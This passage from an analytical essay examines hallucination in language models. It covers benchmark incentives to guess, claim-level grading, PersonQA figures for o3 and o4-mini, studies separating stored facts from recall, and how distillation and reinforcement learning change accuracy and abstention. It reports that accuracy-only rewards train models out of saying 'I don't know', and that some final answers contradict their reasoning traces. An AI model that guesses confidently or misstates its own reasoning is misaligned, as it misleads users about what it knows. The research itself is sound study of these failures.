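### Objections to the incentive argument

Abstaining also makes a model less useful. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published results from a joint exercise in which it ran its own tests on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined as many as 70% of the questions on OpenAI's hallucination tests, which they took without web access. When asked for a short biography of Sarah Fisher Ames, a sculptor known for her busts of Abraham Lincoln, Opus 4 replied that it had no reliable information. OpenAI's o3 wrote a biography that OpenAI presents as correct. OpenAI concluded that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness.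 A test that deducts too much for wrong answers would push every model toward refusing more questions.

Kalai and colleagues accept that no single deduction for wrong answers suits every use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be, so a test that states its scoring rule is less like ordinary use than one that doesn't.

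Telling models the scoring rule may not be enough, either. When the researchers announced that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, all four large models still scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough.

Developers also seem able to resist the incentive to release models that guess, since those facing the same leaderboards have released very different models. The Claude models and gpt-5-thinking-mini often declined to answer, while o4-mini almost never did on SimpleQA. The evidence shows that common tests reward guessing and that a working safeguard can lower a headline score. It doesn't show that OpenAI selected o4-mini because it tends to guess, which would require records of how the company chose among versions.

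### When the unit is a claim

A biography can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false, so a single grade of right, wrong or abstained does not fit it well. Testers instead split the text into separate factual claims and check each one. They commonly use two public sets of prompts, FActScore and LongFact. FActScore contains prompts for biographies of notable people. LongFact contains questions, written by a language model, that require detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts.

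For its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI had o3 list every factual claim in a response that was relevant to the prompt. Another copy of o3, with web access, then checked the claims in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. For example, one sentence in o3's biography of Ames says that she studied art in Boston and Rome and married the portrait painter Joseph Alexander Ames in 1841. That sentence contains about five claims: the two places of study, the husband's name, his profession and the year. If only the year were wrong, four of the five would be true.

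A longer answer can therefore contain more false claims and still be more reliable per claim. In a hypothetical case, two models write about the same person:

| | Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Model B | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |

Model B makes twice as many false claims, but its claims are more likely to be true, and it makes 28 more true ones. Reporting only the share of false claims creates the opposite problem. A model could get a very low share by writing two safe sentences, so testers also need to report the number of true claims.

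Grading whole responses can also change the comparison, because a response with more claims has more chances to contain an error. In the joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI used a test about real people that counts a whole response as a hallucination if one detail is wrong. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-claim biography has a 40% chance of containing an error, and a forty-claim biography has an 87% chance. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no reasoning training, did better on this test than o3 and o4-mini. The difference could come from better recall, more careful abstention, or shorter biographies.

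On the FActScore and LongFact prompts, OpenAI found that the GPT-5 reasoning models, including the mini and nano versions, had lower claim-level error rates than o3 and o4-mini, both with and without web access. The small models' improvement therefore extends beyond declining to answer short questions. But their lower error rates per claim could come from leaving out doubtful details as well as from knowing more.

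### Did o3 and o4-mini just make more claims?

OpenAI attributed o3's errors on PersonQA to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong. On a short-answer test, this means a higher attempt rate. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives accuracy and a "hallucination rate" but no attempt rate, which readers can calculate only if they know what each figure is a share of.

The card does not state this clearly. It describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but defines accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats that definition without adding a denominator. If both figures were shares of attempted questions, they would add up to 100% for each model. They add up to 63% for o1, 92% for o3 and 84% for o4-mini, so at least one of them must have a different denominator. OpenAI's later SimpleQA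 example uses all questions for both figures. If PersonQA works the same way, the results are as follows, in percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempt rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 63 | 25 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 92 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 84 | 57 |

On this reading, OpenAI's explanation accounts for a good part of o3's result. If o3 had attempted the same 92 of every 100 questions but had o1's error rate, it would have given about 23 wrong answers, compared with o1's 16. More attempts alone account for about 7 of the 17 extra wrong answers, and the other 10 come from o3's higher error rate among attempts.

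That higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that o3 knows less. o1 probably declined the questions it found hardest, and a model that attempts them should be wrong more often. o3 made 29 more attempts than o1 and got 12 more right answers. Running o1 with an instruction to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show whether it could have gained as many. Without that test, "more claims overall" is a plausible but unproven explanation for o3's higher rate. o3 scores higher than o1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 points, and lower if the penalty is larger.

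The same explanation does not work for o4-mini, which attempted fewer questions than o3 and still got more of them wrong. Compared with o1, it made 21 more attempts per 100 questions but got 11 fewer right, and answering more questions cannot by itself reduce the number of right answers. Even in the best case, where o4-mini matched o1's attempt rate by abstaining on 21 questions it got wrong, it would have given 27 wrong answers to o1's 16. Both larger models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so o4-mini scores below them whatever the penalty for an error.

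This conclusion also holds under either reading of the denominators, because o4-mini has the highest error rate among attempted questions in both. If accuracy is a share of all questions and the hallucination rate is a share of attempts, the error rates are 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. If accuracy is a share of attempts and the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, they are 53%, 41% and 64%. The conclusion about o3 is less secure, because o3 does worse than o1 in the first case but better in the second.

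OpenAI attributed o4-mini's errors to limited world knowledge, but later wrote in an article on hallucination that it may even be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

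## Do smaller models lack the facts, or fail to reach them?

OpenAI's explanation of o4-mini's errors assumes that a small model knows less than a large one. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a model can fail a factual question for two reasons. Training may never have stored the fact in its parameters, or the fact may be stored but the model doesn't retrieve it when given the question. A larger model or more training text would help with the first problem, while the second requires better use of the facts already stored.

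### How many facts fit in a parameter

The best-known estimate of how much knowledge a model can store comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

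If a model can store about two bits per parameter, even a very small one would have plenty of room for facts. Picking out one year from the past five centuries takes about 9 bits, so a model with a billion parameters could hold over 200 million dates, ignoring the space needed for the names that go with them.

The models reached 2 bits per parameter only after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and after 100 times they held about 1 bit. Obscure facts may appear only a handful of times in real training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* how each appearance adjusts the parameters a little, and how later adjustments from more common material often overwrite that change. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) also found in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that models struggle to memorise infrequent facts. They estimated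 that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

The 2-bit figure has held up fairly well. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. Counting all parameters, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets. They also cite a higher estimate of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues.

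Their main result is less hopeful for small models than it sounds, because it leaves out the table that lists every entity and relation. The number of other parameters needed grew much more slowly than the number of facts. But on the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of the model, so the saving applied to only 1% of it.

### What models of different sizes can recall

These experiments measure what a model could hold under ideal training. To see what released models know, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and tested models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. If DeepSeek's models follow that trend, the smallest model distilled from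 R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, would score about 42 points lower than R1.

Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, release date made no detectable difference to Li's scores for knowledge of obscure facts, after allowing for model size. But on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month. So a recent small reasoning model can match an older, much larger one at science problems and still know far fewer obscure facts. Li's scores count a refusal as a failure to know, so they may understate what cautious models know.

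Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar effect of size when they asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference for accuracy and relevance, and fitted this formula to the results of 16 models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* + constant)

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The two coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in parameters helps as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic. Size and topic explain about 60% of the variation, so much of it depends on other things, such as training.

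In Meta's Llama family, 72% of the references produced by the 405-billion-parameter model were fully correct, and 13% could not be verified. The figures were 63% and 18% for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 30% and 42% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller models' correct references were also to more famous work. The median paper recalled by the 8-billion-parameter model had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the largest model.

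Models below a certain size mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could be verified. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The prompt requested only a list, which gave a model little opportunity to indicate that it had run out of real references.

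Both studies show that small models produce fewer facts, but their results can't establish whether the missing facts are absent from the parameters or stored there but hard to retrieve.

### Testing storage and recall separately

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lack facts or fail to reach them. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They ran 13 models on it, with and without thinking, and graded more than 4 million responses.

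Two of the ten questions test whether a model has stored a fact. In the first, the model has to continue the opening of a Wikipedia article that is cut off just before the fact. For example, one passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, formed in Glasgow in 1985 by three former members of Friends Again "along with bassist", and the correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. The second question gives the same passage but ends by asking for the bassist's name. If the model has stored the fact, a passage so close to its training text should lead the model to produce it. The researchers turned thinking off for both questions so that a model could not reason its way to a fact it had never stored.

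Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask, in different words, which bassist formed the band. The other two reverse the question and ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with the three musicians. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and the grade for a question is

*g* = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model has stored a fact if *g* is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It knows the fact if *g* is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. Passing one of two questions is easier than passing all four, so part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Comparing models is more informative than looking at the size of the gap in any one of them.

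### Results by size

The table shows the percentage of facts with each outcome for ten of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Not stored, not known | Stored, not recalled | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, recalled without thinking | Not stored, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
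| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.9 | 28.1 | 14.6 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
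| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |

OpenAI's explanation looks right for the smallest models. Gemma 3 1B had stored only 15% of the facts and the 27B version 77%, compared with 95% for GPT-5 and 98% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Smaller Gemma models store fewer facts than larger ones, and they also fail to recall a larger share of the facts they do store. That share falls steadily with size, from 91% in the 1B model to 67%, 51% and then 41% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger Gemma model stores more but does not necessarily recall better, because recall failures rise from 13% of all facts in the 1B model to about 32% in the 27B model. But a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored, and the 1B figure is low because that model stored very few.

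The 91% is uncertain because a weak model can sometimes guess the end of a passage from its context, and the test would then count a fact as stored when it wasn't. The researchers chose facts that are hard to guess, but the 1B model stores so few facts that even a small number of lucky guesses would noticeably affect the percentage.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are closer to the commercial models that people complain about, had stored 82.8% and 83.8% of the facts, well above any Gemma model. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini recalled 43.5% of all facts from storage and GPT-5 recalled 61.6%, a gap of about 18 points. GPT-5-mini would have gained 6.6 points if it had stored as many facts as GPT-5 but still recalled only 53% of them, and 10 points if it had instead recalled the facts it did store at GPT-5's rate of 65%. Missing facts therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the gap, and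 weaker recall for the rest.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Most complaints about small reasoning models concern obscure subjects, so the results for rare facts matter most here. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. But of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking, a gap of 21 points.

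The recall gap was larger than the storage gap in ten of the 13 models, including both minis and Gemma 3 27B. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which were missing many of the rare facts. OpenAI's phrase "less world knowledge" therefore describes a 4-billion-parameter model well, but in GPT-5-mini, rare facts are harder than popular ones mostly because the model fails to recall them.

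Reversed questions give more evidence that a model can hold a fact it fails to produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and they were easier for nine of the 13. The models could recognise a name they had failed to supply. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

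### What thinking can recover

Thinking before answering may help a model recall a fact that is stored but hard to reach. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only about 5% to 20% of the facts that the storage tests had not found. Li's results fit this pattern, since the benefit of thinking peaked on moderately obscure questions and vanished on the most obscure ones.

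The table implies that thinking recovered 52% of the facts GPT-5-mini had stored but missed, and 19% of those it had not stored. With thinking, it could get about 67% of the tested facts right, as many as the much larger GPT-4.1 without thinking. But GPT-5 gained almost as much, so its lead over GPT-5-mini narrowed only from 18 points to 17. These totals are slightly too high, because they include facts that a model knew without thinking but got wrong with it.

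A very small model has much less to recover. If thinking recovered facts in Gemma 3 1B at a rate of 65%, the best in the study, it would bring back stored facts amounting to about 9% of the test, compared with 26% for Gemma 3 27B. To answer more questions correctly, the model would have to infer facts it never stored. GPT-5-mini did this more than any other model, for 3.2% of facts, although it may have stored some of these without the tests detecting them. Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such inference may encourage hallucination, because the same steps that lead to a correct guess can lead to a plausible wrong one.

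Gemma 3 1B did far worse than that hypothetical case, gaining only about 1 point from thinking. But neither Gemma 3 nor GPT-4.1 has had reasoning training, and the researchers only prompted them to reason step by step. With this prompting, the three larger Gemma models were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently. A 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning training might recover more, but the study did not test one, nor did it test o4-mini or DeepSeek's distilled models.

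WikiProfile also covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when choosing training text. GPT-5-mini's 83% would probably be much lower on a random sample of everything published online. The model correctly answered only about a fifth of SimpleQA's deliberately hard questions. Missing knowledge may still be the main problem, even in a large model, when the question is about the birthday of someone with no Wikipedia page.

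### From ignorance to a false answer

A model that lacks a fact or fails to recall it hallucinates only if it answers anyway. WikiProfile can't show how often that happens, because its grades exclude responses where the model doesn't try to answer.

For the three most obscure tiers, Li calculated how often models gave a wrong answer rather than refusing when they did not answer correctly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave a wrong answer in 98% to 99% of these cases, compared with 3% to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Many of the questions were about a computer scientist and included an instruction to say so if the model did not know the person.

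GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini had stored almost the same share of the facts in WikiProfile, so a difference in knowledge can hardly explain why GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer and GPT-4.1-mini did not. This result also doesn't fit the idea that reasoning models are the ones that make things up, since GPT-5-mini is the one trained to reason.

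## Does training a model to reason make it hallucinate more?

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini differ in more than reasoning training, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. It is better to compare a reasoning model with the model its developer started from, because the two are the same size and learned most of their facts from the same text. Yao and colleagues did this in May 2025, as far as the released models allowed, by pairing 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Four of the 12 were trained with a cold start followed by reinforcement learning, three with reinforcement learning alone, and five with distillation alone.

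Each model answered the SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions from stored knowledge, and Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's reasoning models, graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, first by the counterpart and then by the reasoning model.

| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 | +3.5 |
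| | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 | +2.5 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 | +1.7 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 | +1.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 | −16.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 | −9.8 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 | −4.7 |
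| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | −9.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | −2.8 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | −1.7 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | −2.0 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | −0.4 |

All four models that had a cold start and then reinforcement learning did slightly better than their counterparts on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA, even the 9-billion-parameter GLM model. GLM-4-Z1-32B's 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA could easily be chance. The TriviaQA gains of 2 to 4 points are too large to be chance, since the test has nearly 18,000 questions.

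Reinforcement learning alone mostly lowered accuracy. All three models did worse on TriviaQA, where MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost about two-thirds of its accuracy. The only gain was on SimpleQA, where DeepMath-Zero improved by 0.6 points.

Distillation lowered the two-test average in all five models, by 9.6 points in Llama 8B but only 2.0 in Llama 70B. Qwen3-14B lost the least, but its training included more than imitation.

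### Do small models lose more?

DeepSeek distilled both Llama and Qwen models at two of these sizes, and in each family the smaller model lost more accuracy. Llama 8B lost 27% of its average accuracy after distillation, while Llama 70B lost 4%. Qwen lost 8% at 14 billion parameters and 5% at 32 billion. This suggests that the effects of size and training compound, since a small model starts with fewer facts and then loses a larger share of them.

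Whether small or large models lose more depends on the test. On TriviaQA, Llama 8B lost 16 points and Llama 70B gained one. On SimpleQA, the larger model lost more in both families. Llama 70B lost 5.0 points and Llama 8B lost 3.3, while the larger Qwen model lost 2.3 and the smaller one lost none. So the small models lost fairly well-known facts, while the large ones lost mainly obscure facts, few of which the small models could produce even before the training.

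One possible cause is that new training overwrites old facts, which would do more damage in smaller models. Yao and colleagues tested a version of this by measuring how far each model's parameters had moved on average. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters had moved almost 300 times as far as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its TriviaQA score rose 2.7 points while DeepMath-Zero's fell 20.1. An average over billions of parameters is a crude measure, but DeepMath-Zero's had changed so little that its lower score probably has more to do with how it answers than with forgotten facts.

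Among models trained with reinforcement learning alone, TriviaQA scores also fell far more for the two with 7 billion parameters than for the one with 32 billion. But each model was trained by a different team on different data, so size is only one of the differences between them.

Yao and colleagues tested only one small model trained with both a cold start and reinforcement learning, GLM-4-Z1-9B. Its results suggest that a small model can learn to reason without losing facts, but the evidence is weak because its developer has not released the model it started from. They compared it instead with GLM-4-9B, another model of the same size, so the whole gain could come from a better starting model.

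### What the wrong answers look like

Yao and colleagues looked for two patterns in the reasoning traces behind wrong answers. One was "flaw repetition", in which the model keeps rewording the same faulty line of thought. When asked what Daemon Targaryen tells Rhaenyra about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating one false quotation and never gave an answer.

In a "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, although the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band.)

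The researchers had Qwen3-32B search the wrong answers of three models for these patterns. The figures are percentages of each model's wrong answers.

| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
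| Distilled Qwen | Distillation | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Both patterns were most common in the models that had lost accuracy, but they explain only a minority of the errors. Even for DeepMath-Zero on SimpleQA, at least 77% of the wrong answers showed neither pattern. It is also unclear which distilled model was compared, because the paper's text lists a 32-billion-parameter version and its table lists a 7-billion-parameter one.

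*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found a different main cause, incorrect reasoning steps, which led to most of the errors in a sample of 200. It also found much higher hallucination rates after both large-scale reinforcement learning and training on long traces. One of its tests, TruthfulQA, targets popular misconceptions, and another, HaluEval, counts false judgements rather than forgotten facts. Its results therefore don't contradict the small gains in recall that Yao and colleagues measured.

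Yao and colleagues also measured calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and, like Wei and colleagues, used agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error fell from 14.6 to 12.0 points in GLM-4-Z1-32B. It rose by 4.2 points in DeepMath-Zero, to 15.6, and by 1.5 in the distilled Qwen 14B, to 12.7. Qwen3-14B had the largest rise, 7.3 points, and the highest error, 18.3, even though its TriviaQA accuracy had improved.

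Agreement between repeated answers may be a poor measure of confidence in distilled models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares several versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter base. Supervised fine-tuning on other models' reasoning traces removed an average of 62% of the variety in meaning among repeated answers across 15 tasks, while versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of it. Few of those tasks resemble trivia, but if imitation makes a model's answers more uniform in general, ten matching answers are weaker evidence that the model has learned the fact, and calibration based on agreement will get worse.

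### What the accuracy scores leave out

The main scores in the study by Yao and colleagues measure accuracy, which counts both false answers and abstentions as errors. Llama 8B failed to answer 36.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly before distillation and 52.8% after. If the distilled model declined 20% of the questions and the original declined none, the distilled model would have given fewer false answers despite its lower accuracy. DeepMath-Zero's endless repetition also counts as an error, though a model that never reaches an answer has not given a false one.

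The choice of counterparts makes this problem worse. The researchers showed both the base and chat-style models three worked examples so that the base models, which only continue text, would give answers in a usable form. After seeing these examples, a base model will probably answer the next question, whereas a model trained for conversation may decline.

Some of the pairs also don't include the model that the reasoning model was trained from. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but the researchers compared R1 with the finished chat version of V3 because the base model was too expensive to run. The two Qwen3-32B results come from one trained model with its thinking switched on and off, so they show the effect of thinking rather than of training.

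A similar doubt applies to Llama 70B, which Yao and colleagues label a base model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of when models decline to answer, says DeepSeek started from the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained for conversation. If Yao and colleagues tested that version too, their Llama comparison uses a base model at 8 billion parameters but a chat model at 70 billion. Some of the apparent effect of size could then come from the difference between base and chat models.

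Yao and colleagues trained "probes", small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its answer will be right. They report that probes worked worse on models trained by one method alone, but this result is unusable. Nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, which suggests a copying mistake. One of them is 15.5%, far worse than a coin toss would do on a yes-or-no prediction. No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared.

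The researchers acknowledge that they trained none of the models, so they could not hold data, training steps and settings constant. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, likewise argues that the results suggest hypotheses about training but cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because data, rewards and optimisation changed together.

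### Reinforcement learning and "I don't know"

Experiments that control the training have found a clearer effect on abstention. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and any other response, including "I don't know", earned 0.

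A reward based only on accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. An honest "I don't know" counts as a failure, just as an invented answer does, so training tends to make both less likely.

Shi and colleagues then gave the models three sets of questions that have no answer:

- 600 mathematical word problems from a set called UMWP
- 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located
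- 246 competition problems that the researchers had made unsolvable and checked by hand

In one problem, the model must find the number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The researchers made the problem unsolvable by removing the fact that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Training removed much of an ability that was already weak, since the models had averaged at most about 20% refusals across the three sets beforehand.

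The researchers repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused to answer, first after ordinary training and then after training on this mixture.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Unsolvable competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 0 → 1 |
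| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 1 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 2 → 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 0 → 75 |

Both runs used the same method and differed only in the mix of problems and the matching reward, so reinforcement learning does not in itself stop a model from abstaining. The three larger models learned to refuse while mostly losing 5 points or less of accuracy on solvable mathematics, though up to 8 on one small test. The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed with the 10% mixture and needed 30% before it refused about nine in ten.

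The SelfAware figures make these results look more relevant to obscure facts than they are. A model may not know a minor engineer's birth year, but that question has an answer, unlike a question about where all aliens live. The study's answerable questions were also all mathematical, so the tests would not have shown whether a model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions also refuses many ordinary ones.

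Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss in models that other developers had trained. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They tested Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1, after successive stages of training, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human-style preferences generally made it abstain more often when it should. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage, then made it abstain less.

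Models trained on example traces also abstained less. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B and s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they started from. Their traces often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. Size made almost no difference to abstention among Llama chat models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, so a larger model would not have helped. The automatic judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a drop this large but not to settle small differences.

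### One starting model, several kinds of training

Even if reinforcement learning often discourages abstention, two studies suggest that it can improve recall. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) used PopQA, a set of short questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. They trained Qwen3-8B on facts it had probably never seen, judging by how often the subject and answer appear together in a large collection of text. They then tested it on facts that are common in such text but that it had failed to produce in three tries.

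The model answered 10.1% of these questions correctly after reinforcement learning, but only 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. A model that fails a question three times can still get it right by luck on the fourth try, but the low rate after fine-tuning suggests that luck explains little of the gain. The results for a 30-billion-parameter model were similar, at 7.05% and 0.64%.

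The researchers also changed one part of the training at a time. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on correct answers it had written before training raised the score to only 2.4%. Collecting new answers from the model as it improved raised the score to 9.6%, nearly as high as full reinforcement learning. Distillation uses a fixed set of text from another model, which is one possible explanation for the losses in distilled models.

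A comparison of finished Qwen models with 32 billion parameters supports the same conclusion. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, the version distilled from R1 scored 37.5%, about the same as the chat version (37.9%) and well below a reasoning version (48.2%). This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because Alibaba has not fully disclosed how it trained its versions.

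In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, telling the models to answer without thinking first. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Here are the percentages of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Natural Questions is a set of real queries to Google.

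| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

The two Qwen and Olmo models in the study also improved most with reinforcement learning on the first three tests. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always damage recall in a small model, so the large TriviaQA losses of MiMo-7B-RL-Zero and DeepMath-Zero must have another explanation. A likely explanation is that they trained on mathematics and similar checkable problems, which never rewarded them for recalling a fact.

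The starting models could usually produce the same answers within 256 samples, so training had mainly made correct answers more likely rather than adding facts. But the reward again gave no credit for abstaining, and some of the gain may come from questions the starting models had declined. None of the methods helped much with the obscure questions in SimpleQA.

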